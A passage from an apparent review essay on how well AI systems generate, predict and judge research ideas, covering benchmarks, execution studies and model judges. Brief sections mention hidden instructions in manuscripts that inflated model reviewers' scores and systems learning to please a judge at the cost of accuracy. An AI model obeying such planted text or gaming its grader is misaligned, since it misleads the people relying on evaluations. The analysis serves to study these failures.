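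The choice matters only in the 32 pairs where one idea works and the other does not. If the team chooses at random, it finds 16 working ideas in those pairs and 4 in the pairs where both ideas work, for a total of 20. If it follows a predictor that is right 77% of the time, it finds 4 + 0.77 × 32, or about 29. Finding that many at random would take about 143 tests, so the predictor saves roughly 30% of the experiments. A predictor with 63.6% accuracy would find about 24.

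The predictor can't help with the 64 pairs in which both ideas fail. In about seven other pairs, it rejects the only idea that works, and the team never finds out because it doesn't test rejected ideas. If the team later trains a new predictor on its own results, the data won't include those successes.

With more than two candidates, it also matters how well the predictor judges the size of the differences between them. Suppose predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. An idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above average will, on average, have an outcome r × z standard deviations above average. In a large group, the highest prediction is about as many standard deviations above average as the best outcome, so choosing the idea with the highest prediction gives, on average, a fraction r of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. Since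 r is the square root of R², Bansal and colleagues calculate this fraction for Opus 5.5 as √0.49, or about 70%.

#### Choosing an agent's next experiment

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested how much such choices help a working agent. They used the 20 tasks of AIRS-Bench, with the usual 24 hours for each. Their agent normally writes one new program at a time and runs it. The modified version writes 15, and a language model compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, using the scores of earlier attempts as evidence. The agent then runs only the winner. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes and compares the programs, so the improvement doesn't come from adding a stronger model.

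A second version spends up to five minutes on small pilot experiments before choosing, perhaps by training on part of the data.

| How the agent chooses | Average score after 24 hours | Hours needed to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| A model reads the programs | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| A model also runs pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Always the program with the best validation score | 0.748 | not reported |

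A score of 0 matches the worst agent in the original study, and 1 matches the best published result. The last row is a hypothetical ceiling, because the researchers ran all 15 programs each time without counting the extra computing. Reading the programs achieved about 42% of the gain in that row, and pilot experiments raised this to 70%.

The gain at a fixed budget is modest. When Foster and colleagues compared random runs on the same task, the guided agent beat the unguided one about 59% of the time, with a 95% range that barely excluded 50%. The nine-hour saving looks more impressive, probably because the unguided agent improved slowly towards the end. Even choosing programs by their true test scores, which the agent cannot see, would have added only 0.075, so this agent also needs better programs to choose from.

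In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs, three leading models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone. Combining the three models' choices gave at most 69% accuracy, while five minutes of pilot experiments raised it to 78.5% and four hours raised it to 84%. Agents can also use specialised predictors to screen programs with less compute. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that learned from records of past runs and predicted outcomes better than two much larger general models.

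#### Watching the start of a run

Researchers often stop a training run early if it looks unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make the forecast behind this decision. Models received the first 20% of the curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and usually some of the code, and had to predict the rest. A forecast that repeated the last value shown scored 0, and a perfect one scored 1.

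On smooth curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program that had no information about the experiment. Knowing what the experiment was about clearly helped on the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. There, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. In another test, a change in the code took effect only after the visible part of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this change, while predicting that the run ahead at the end of the visible part would finish ahead was correct for 46% of pairs.

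However, no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. This limits the savings, since failing runs are the ones a laboratory would most like to stop early.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

Pilot experiments are less practical in fields where a single trial needs live animals or time on a large laser. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions in physics, biology and chemistry with 405 questions from papers that appeared after March 2025. For one question, the model had to predict whether brown or white-faced capuchin monkeys would be more socially tolerant and better at solving food puzzles that researchers gave them. The brown capuchins were both. Other questions require a number or a written answer, which a model judge marks against an expert's rubric. The models had no web search, so they could not look up the papers.

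The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human specialists scored about 20%. These figures cannot be compared with the 77% for pairs of AI methods, because that test had only two possible answers. Numerical answers had to fall within a set range, which could be narrow. For one question about an optical device, the paper gave no margin of error, so the designers accepted only answers between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are well behind current models.

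The more useful finding is about calibration, or how well a forecaster's confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues used a looser test, in which they asked people and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment, and checked whether accuracy rose with the rating.

The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Their confidence ratings also did little to predict whether they were right.

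This makes the experts' predictions much more useful than the models', even though their overall accuracy was no better. The experts were right on about 20% of all questions and on at least 5% at every rating, so at most about a fifth of the questions can have had the highest rating. In a set of 100 experiments, that might be 20, and the experts would be right about 16 of them. A laboratory could reasonably leave those 20 until last, but if it postponed the 20 that a model considered most predictable, the model would be wrong about 16 of them.

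The models did better on questions that experts rated as predictable. A laboratory could therefore ask an expert which outcomes are predictable, then ask a model to predict them. It is unknown whether newer models can judge predictability themselves, because the study predates them.

### Predicting a paper's reception

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by citations. Its dataset, SciJudgeBench, contains over 720,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has far more citations than the other. The model reads the titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

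Tong and colleagues' best fine-tuned model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The fine-tuned model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. Tong and colleagues argue that citations reflect the judgement of a whole research community, and they cite the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are also free and plentiful, unlike the expert ratings in TASTE.

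A smaller, informal test gave much worse results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read short summaries of the ideas in 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. All three did poorly at predicting how the papers ranked by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. The difference may come from the choice of papers. The 38 papers dealt with similar problems and all had at least 20 citations, whereas two papers in SciJudgeBench can share a field but have quite different topics. Recognising a popular topic is probably easier than predicting which of several papers on that topic will be cited most.

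Citation counts are also difficult to predict. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a set of forecasting tasks built from 98,000 recent AI papers. In one task, the system sees a paper's authors, main references and abstract, and predicts how many citations it will receive in its first year. The average is between five and six. Ai2, the research institute that led the project, reports in its announcement, *PreScience* (2026), that even predictions based on the best combinations of information had large errors, and that the most cited papers were the hardest to predict.

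The project also includes predicting who will work together, which earlier papers they will build on and what they will write. When the researchers chained these predictions to simulate a year of AI research, the simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the real ones.

Ajith and colleagues call citations an imperfect proxy for scientific impact. Citations are an even weaker sign that a paper is right. Researchers may cite a paper because they use its data, want to beat its method or think it is mistaken. Well-known authors have more readers, and a crowded field has more people who might cite a paper. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model's reasons for its choice included the papers' topics, practical relevance and citation momentum, none of which depends on whether the results are correct.

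If *Skip What You Know* had left out the mislabelled emails, its method would have had no known drawback, and the paper might well have collected more citations. Tong and colleagues have already used their citation model to train another model to propose research ideas, so this kind of bias could affect which ideas the second model proposes.

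## Whether ideas that experts rate highly succeed when carried out

In the 2024 study of idea novelty, an expert could review a proposal in about half an hour. When researchers later carried out some of the same proposals, each took about 100 hours and cost about $2,700 in pay. A benchmark can test ideation cheaply by collecting experts' ratings if those ratings predict how ideas turn out. Otherwise, a high score shows only that a proposal looks promising on paper. *Ideation Arena* and TASTE both depend on experts' judgments being predictive, because they treat experts' preferences between untested proposals as correct.

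### What happened to 43 of the ideas

Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study, and 43 finished. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random, anonymous idea on one of them. The finished projects came from 19 human ideas and 24 ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 113 hours on a human idea and 94 on an AI idea.

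Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing who or what had proposed the ideas. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, using a form much like the 2024 one. The main difference was that reviewers now scored "effectiveness" on the measured result instead of a forecast. An effectiveness score of 5 means mixed results. *Skip What You Know* would probably get about a 5, because it saves time on correct labels but loses accuracy on wrong ones.

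| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. If scores for both kinds of idea really fell equally, differences this large would arise by chance at most 2.5% of the time, after correcting for testing several measures.

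Whether the human ideas were better after execution is much less certain. When Si and colleagues counted every review as a separate data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same paper are not independent, and when each idea counted once, none of the differences was significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they turned out worse. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 means that a major AI conference would reject the paper.

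A benchmark also needs ratings that separate better ideas from worse ones within each group, and the ratings did this poorly. The correlation between expected and measured effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation between ratings before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement ratings afterward.

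These correlations are very imprecise, though. With 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in the original ratings also limits how high a correlation can be. For novelty, the agreement between two halves of the 2024 reviewers implies that a full panel's average score had a reliability of about 0.42, so its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome could be no higher than about 0.65 (√0.42). The results are consistent with the ratings having anywhere from no predictive value to a moderate amount.

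### Other explanations for the fall

Si and colleagues checked whether the people carrying out the ideas had damaged the AI ones by changing them. They reviewed every proposed change and found about three per idea in both groups, none to the central method. The changes most likely to have done damage were in six AI ideas, where automatic evaluation replaced the planned evaluation by people. One of these ideas had impressed its first reviewers with a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. A model judged the results instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of manual evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas changed the difference between the groups' falls in effectiveness only from 1.83 points to 1.87, so these changes don't explain the difference.

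Weaker work on the AI ideas is also an unlikely cause. The people assigned to them spent fewer hours but had typically published more papers, and reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality. The effect of the 23 dropouts is harder to assess. Si and colleagues attribute all but one to personal reasons, but people with tedious projects may have been more likely to quit and give a personal reason.

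Reviewers applied different standards once they had results. Si and colleagues sorted the comments by subject and found that the first reviewers had often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." The later reviewers noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poor results. Stricter standards alone would have lowered both groups' scores, so they cannot explain why the AI ideas lost more. They could explain it if the AI proposals sounded plausible but had more weaknesses that the first reviewers missed, but that would be a fault in the ideas and the first ratings, not in the study.

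The fall in novelty scores is odd, since a disappointing experiment doesn't make an idea less original. The later reviewers spent longer on each review, 52 minutes on average, and may have found more prior work. But changes in an idea's novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall score, which suggests that a poor general impression lowered every score.

#### Regression to the mean

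A more serious objection is regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because luck contributed to the high ones. Random assignment doesn't prevent this when the sample is small. AI ideas led human ideas in expected effectiveness by 0.3 to 0.4 points across the whole 2024 study, but by 1.2 points among the 43 ideas that people completed.

If the extra 0.8 points were luck, that much of the 1.83-point difference would have appeared even if carrying out the ideas had revealed nothing about them. Luck accounts for at most 0.8 points, because the completed AI ideas may really have been better than the rest. Still, the remaining point or so might not be statistically significant on its own.

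This objection does not apply to novelty, because the completed ideas had almost the same average novelty score as the full set. The AI ideas still dropped by about a point on novelty, while the human ideas did not drop. Regression to the mean may therefore have inflated the gap in effectiveness, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

### Later studies with newer models

All the AI ideas in the study came from a 2024 model and concerned prompting, so the results may not apply to current models or other kinds of research. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested newer models with an automated system that wrote and ran the code for each idea. One task was to improve the training of a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. Each model proposed 500 ideas over ten rounds, and after the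 first round it had access to earlier results.

| Model | Average new method | Best new method | Best change of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.5% | 61.6% | 50.4% |

The average new method made the model worse, which is consistent with the 2025 result. Yet the best ideas were far better than the standard method. The top score was 0.6 points above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment, though the best of 500 attempts could easily lead by that much through luck. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, the best AI solution cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

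A laboratory that can run hundreds of experiments needs only a few excellent ideas and a way to recognise them, even if most of its ideas fail. Training a model to raise its average result can make those excellent ideas harder to find. When Si and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for ideas that worked, its average result improved but its best result did not. By the end of training, 119 of every 128 proposals on the second task were for one of two simple changes.

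Anthropic has had stronger results with agents that test their own ideas. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and the gain did not carry over to production.

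In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had also outscored 28 safety researchers at finding ways to correct faults such as deception in small models. On deception, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that Claude can find effective methods by trial and error, but it doesn't show much about how good its untested ideas are.

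In economics, ideas still seem to be the weaker part of AI-written papers. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 papers produced entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Language models trained on publication decisions scored a summary of each idea, and another model scored the execution. The human papers scored higher by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution, and Li attributes about 71% of the total gap to ideas. That share is 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), so it depends on how noisy each score is as well as on real differences between the papers. Experts scored neither part, and the human papers had already passed a demanding selection.

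Some AI-generated ideas have worked in laboratory tests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that experts selected three of a Google research system's hypotheses for treating liver disease, and that two worked in miniature lab-grown livers. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of non-cancer drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells. Three of the 12 pairs tested beat the positive controls, which were combinations included for comparison. After seeing the results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, and three showed some benefit from combining the drugs, which is a lower bar than beating the controls. Neither result shows how human ideas would have done in the same tests, or whether ideas that experts had rejected would also have worked.

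None of these studies shows whether the gap has narrowed, because none compares experts' ratings of the same human and AI ideas before and after execution. The initial ratings may also have changed. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who were not told the source scored proposals from AI agents below 2026 papers on most measures, whereas the 2024 reviewers had favoured the AI. This time the human work had the advantage of being finished research, and the reviewers often recognised the AI proposals. But if experts have become harder to impress, AI scores will have less room to fall after execution, and the gap could narrow even if the ideas are no better.

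#### Optimising for the rating

Ratings may become less reliable when a system learns to produce ideas that score well. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this on claims about the design of small neural networks. Other researchers had already trained all of these networks, so a program could check each claim exactly. When Yang and Shi adjusted the software around a model to raise a model judge's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

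That judge was a model, so experts might have resisted better. Selection itself did not cause the problem. In another version, Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and kept ten, under instructions to choose those it believed but expected other models to doubt. About 83% of the kept claims were true, compared with 79% when it proposed ten without selecting from a larger set. However, its choices don't seem to have matched its own probability estimates. When Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely each claim was, it gave at least a 55% chance of being true to 27% of the claims it had kept and 45% of those it had left out.

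Revising the text alone can have a similar effect. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs. Chance alone would give about 13, so the judge was not much better than chance at recognising the version that had been through experiments.

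### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive study would carry out ideas that experts rated low, middling and high. Current models and human researchers would propose ideas on the same topics, with the same time and the same number of drafts to choose from. At least 11 experts, the number needed for a dependable novelty score, would rate each idea and estimate the chance that it beats a named method by a stated margin.

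Two teams would then carry out each idea independently, because results depend on who does the work. In the January 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics task to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of Sonnet's ideas to run. The measure of success would be fixed in advance. When the projects were finished, one new panel would review the papers and another would rate the original proposals again. Comparing the two panels' ratings would show the effect of the results themselves, without distortion from lucky first scores or changes in standards over time.

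The number of ideas depends on how weak a relationship the study needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, it would need about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

ideas, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a correlation of 0.3 this is 85 ideas, and for 0.2 it is 194. Carrying out 85 ideas twice at the 2025 rates of pay would cost about $450,000, before computing and reviews. Agents could do it for less, provided that several different agents tried each idea.

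The researchers should calculate the correlation separately for human and AI ideas. Ratings might predict results reasonably well for human proposals, since people usually know which parts of a plan they could carry out. They might fail for AI proposals, since a model can describe an impressive experiment on a dataset that doesn't exist. One AI idea in the 2025 study relied on a nonexistent dataset, which the researcher assigned to the idea had to drop.

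## Whether model judges can stand in for experts

Getting eleven expert ratings for every idea, or having an expert spend tens of hours grading one replication of a paper, is too expensive for most benchmarks. Model judges are cheap enough for both jobs, but a judge can be good at one and bad at the other. Grading a replication involves checking facts, such as whether a program removes an email after sorting it correctly, while rating ideas involves judging quality, such as whether *Skip What You Know* was a better idea than its rivals, and experts often disagree about quality. A judge that does well on both may still fail once developers use its scores to train or select the systems it grades.

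### Checking facts about an output

Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's model judge with JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers. They wrote some of these from scratch, made others by altering the original code, and marked every rubric requirement by hand. The judge then marked the same requirements.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | – |
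| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it was nearly as good as o1 at a twelfth of the cost, but acknowledges that it is less accurate than an expert. Its accuracy was 83%, so about one mark in six was wrong.

Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 17% of the requirements that an attempt meets and wrongly passes 17% of those it doesn't. An attempt that deserves 20% would score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30%, and one that deserves 80% would score about 70%. Weak systems would score too high and strong ones too low. PaperBench's judge can't have wrongly passed this large a share of unmet requirements in every real attempt, because o3-mini's attempts averaged only 2.6%. The judge probably makes most of its mistakes on code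 that looks plausible, which better agents produce more often.

JudgeEval dates from 2025, and model judges have improved since. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no checks. About two thirds of the checks concern research reports written by AI, and the rest concern records of agents working on software. Two groups of people marked every check separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

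Each score is a balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of met requirements that the judge passes and the percentage of unmet requirements that it fails. A judge that gives every requirement the same mark therefore scores 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Software records |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
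| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best model judge for each kind of work was about as accurate as a person, but no single model was this accurate on both. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from settling their own disagreements. The software records were harder for the models, probably because they were about seven times as long as the reports and the evidence was scattered among failed attempts and repairs.

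Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly made two kinds of mistake. They accepted partial evidence as complete, or added conditions that the requirement didn't mention. In one example, an assistant had to keep its hidden instructions secret. It correctly refused to reveal a password-like key, but described the hidden rule when explaining why. The judge passed the response because of the refusal, even though the explanation had revealed part of the instructions.

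These results cover only criteria that someone can check. The researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and real rubrics may contain more such criteria.

#### Letting the judge open the files

Model judges make some mistakes because they don't have access to the evidence. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, built a judge called Gandalf that can open an agent's files and run code on a copy of its work. They compared it with three existing judges on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria, such as whether a spreadsheet's total follows from its inputs. Two bankers marked each criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

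The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About two thirds of the criteria were met, so two people marking at random in those proportions would agree about 55% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a κ of 0.82, which is high.

Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, misjudged 9.2% of the criteria. Archipelago, a judge that reads text extracted from the files, misjudged 10.3% and cost nearly five times as much. The difference was much larger on a second set of tasks, such as sending messages and booking appointments, where Gandalf misjudged 5.3% of criteria and Archipelago 21.8%. Judging these tasks often requires checking what changed in the agent's calendar or inbox.

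Gandalf was still less accurate than an expert. Two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria, and because each criterion was a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them was wrong each time. That implies an average error rate of about 4% per banker, and Gandalf's was roughly double that. Its error rate was 4.8% when confirming a figure against its source but 15.4% when tracing a value across several files, a task that is common in replication. The same team designed Gandalf and the test, and the test covered banking rather than research, though many of the checks are similar.

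Model judges can therefore do much of the factual checking if they are given the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) similarly found that, in cancer research, GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting evidence from papers and appraising it in a structured form, but their criticism of methods still needed improvement.

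### What agreement with experts means

On questions of quality, a judge's agreement with an expert means little until we know how often experts agree with one another. Suppose a judge and an expert each choose the better of two proposals 100 times and make the same choice in 70. That sounds mediocre. But assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

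A = a² + (1 − a)²

Experts who are each right 72% of the time agree with one another only 60% of the time. A perfect judge would match each expert 72% of the time, because every mismatch would be the expert's mistake, so a model judge that matched them 70% of the time would be close to the maximum. If the experts agreed with one another 90% of the time, a perfect judge would match each of them about 95% of the time, and 70% would be poor. In TASTE, researchers agreed on 77% of the final pairs, which by the same calculation gives a maximum of about 87%.

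A judge can also reach high agreement without being useful. One that marked every banking criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time but would miss every unmet criterion, so Dücker and colleagues scored judges mainly on how well they found unmet criteria.

### Judging novelty

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) report the least favourable evidence on quality in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They had judges assess research questions rather than full proposals, so that feasibility would not affect the scores. For *Skip What You Know*, the question might be "Does a model need to keep seeing examples that it already classifies correctly?"

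RQ-Bench contains 1,434 questions from 746 computer-science papers. Language models reconstructed each question from the paper's contributions and the gaps it identified in earlier work. People checked 50 of the reconstructions and approved them all. Six models then read the earlier papers behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on each of originality, non-obviousness, and how well it addressed a gap. Only the best of a model's five scores counted.

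When the judges scored each question alone, both scored GPT-5.5's best question higher for non-obviousness than the authors' question in 27% of cases. This rose to 49% when they scored all six questions side by side. Most of the increase came from ties that the judges now broke in the model's favour, rather than from authors' questions that they had rated highly before and now rated lower.

These figures overstate the judges' preference, because the model had five questions and the authors had one. If a judge ranked the six questions at random, one of the model's would come first 83% of the time. Gemini's preference for GPT-5.5 in 79% of the side-by-side comparisons is therefore not by itself evidence of bias.

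The comparison with experts is more informative. Two experts who didn't know the source of the questions compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one on 50 items, and chose the less obvious:

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
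| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said that many of the model's questions were framed as research gaps but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. In the example, a narrow question might be whether one method of ordering emails still works with a different confidence threshold.

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the items and with the judges on only 22% to 40%. Sinhahajari and colleagues treat this as a serious warning about model judges. It is, but the experts' agreement is weaker than it looks. Given how often each expert made each choice, chance alone would produce agreement of

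0.14 × 0.38 + 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.08 × 0.06 ≈ 0.49

so κ is only about 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the bankers. Expert 2's preference for the authors' questions, 28 to 19, could also be chance. The study provides good evidence that the judges' overall preference differed from the experts', particularly Expert 1's. It can't show which individual questions were novel, because the experts hardly agreed on that.

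#### Asking about narrowness instead

Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked the judges which question was less tied to a single source. The judges now favoured the authors' questions on 82% and 90% of items. These choices matched Expert 1's on non-obviousness 72% and 76% of the time, which the researchers consider strong agreement.

However, a program that always chose the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 78% of the time and Expert 2 56% of the time. The narrowness judgements did worse on both counts, with 46% and 50% for Expert 2. They agreed with the experts' overall preference but did little to identify the items on which an expert preferred the model's question.

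In another test, the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that Gemini used to write questions. Its questions became broader, but the Gemini judge scored them lower for novelty, with originality falling from 2.39 to 1.90. Developers who relied on that judge might have rejected the new prompt. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, so breadth alone had not solved the problem.

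### Model reviews of finished papers

Model judges do better on finished papers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and publishes their reviews. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 45 of these papers and the same guidelines as the human evaluators. One of the study's researchers works at The Unjournal.

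GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, compared with 0.43 between two individual experts. The comparison is unfair to the experts, because averaging removes some of the noise from their ratings. If r is the model's correlation with an average of k experts, and h is the correlation between two experts, the model's expected correlation with a single expert is

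r × √((1 + (k − 1) × h) / k)

With 1.9 experts per paper, this gives 0.44, almost the same as the figure for a second expert. The true figure could be much higher or lower because there are so few papers.

The model was less successful at identifying very good and very bad papers, whose ratings it pulled towards the middle. On average, it rated papers 6.4 points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale. The ordinary correlation between its ratings and the experts', which depends on the sizes of the differences as well as the order, was 0.34, compared with 0.57 between experts. Its written reviews raised nearly all of the experts' main concerns for some papers but missed important ones for others. Another model matched its concerns to the experts', so these results depend partly on that model's judgement.

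*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) similarly found that models could often tell which articles experts had recommended but had trouble reproducing finer ratings. Newer models don't necessarily fix this. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, GPT-5 graded more strictly than GPT-4o but still fell short in judging originality and significance.

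#### Small studies and shifting scales

Results for untested ideas vary a lot between studies. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, had three doctoral students rate 20 AI-written ideas. Applying the same correction for averaging gives these correlations:

| Quality being rated | Judge with one student | One student with another |
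|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Novelty compared with eight supplied papers | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Novelty compared with papers found by searching | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The judges seem to match a student on novelty but not on quality, though 20 ideas are too few to be sure. Wang and colleagues ran a larger test on 277 other ideas, using the model that had judged novelty against the supplied papers. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with the reference scores, and no model they tried exceeded about 0.21.

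Three leading models also rated the quality of the same 900 ideas. Agreement between their scores was 0.20, where 1 is perfect, but it rose to 0.55 after adjusting for some judges being stricter than others. Changing a benchmark's judge can therefore raise or lower quality scores even when the ideas are no different. Comparing systems under a single judge avoids this problem, but the judge's preferences still affect the ranking.

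### When a system has a reason to please the judge

Early research on model judges, mostly with ordinary chat answers, found that some favoured longer answers or answers from their own family of models. A small preference like this may do little harm in a one-off test but become important when developers use the judge's scores to select the best outputs.

RQ-Bench shows little sign that model judges favour models from their own family. In the side-by-side test of non-obviousness, the Gemini judge gave Gemini a win rate 5.8 points above DeepSeek's, and the DeepSeek judge also put Gemini ahead, by 3.3 points. Any favouritism was therefore small, though this comparison covers only two judges and one task. Both judges also gave GPT-5.5 the highest scores, although neither comes from OpenAI. This is weaker evidence, because a judge biased towards its own family could still give a much better model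 a higher score.

Experts in *Ideation Arena* also leaned slightly towards longer proposals, so using experts wouldn't remove the preference for length. Judges may also favour a confident or professional style. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that judges reward proposals for saying they fill a research gap, without checking whether the gap matters. Klotzbücher and colleagues also point to deliberate manipulation, since invisible instructions in a manuscript raised model reviewers' scores in simulated peer review.

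#### Training against the judge

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the method by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of faulty attempts at random. If a system makes 20 faulty attempts and keeps any that passes, its chance of getting at least one through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Grading each attempt several times would help with random mistakes, but not if the judge always accepts a certain kind of faulty work, such as a results table that the code never produced. A system could learn to produce that kind of work every time.

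In Yang and Shi's study, optimising for a judge's ratings made a system's claims less accurate, whereas researchers agreed with the judge where it preferred Faraday's replications. The results may differ because Faraday's judge could rerun the work, while a rating of novelty and quality doesn't establish whether a claim is true. But the two studies also differ in many other ways. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether training agents with their more accurate judge would improve them.

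### How defenders would improve the judges

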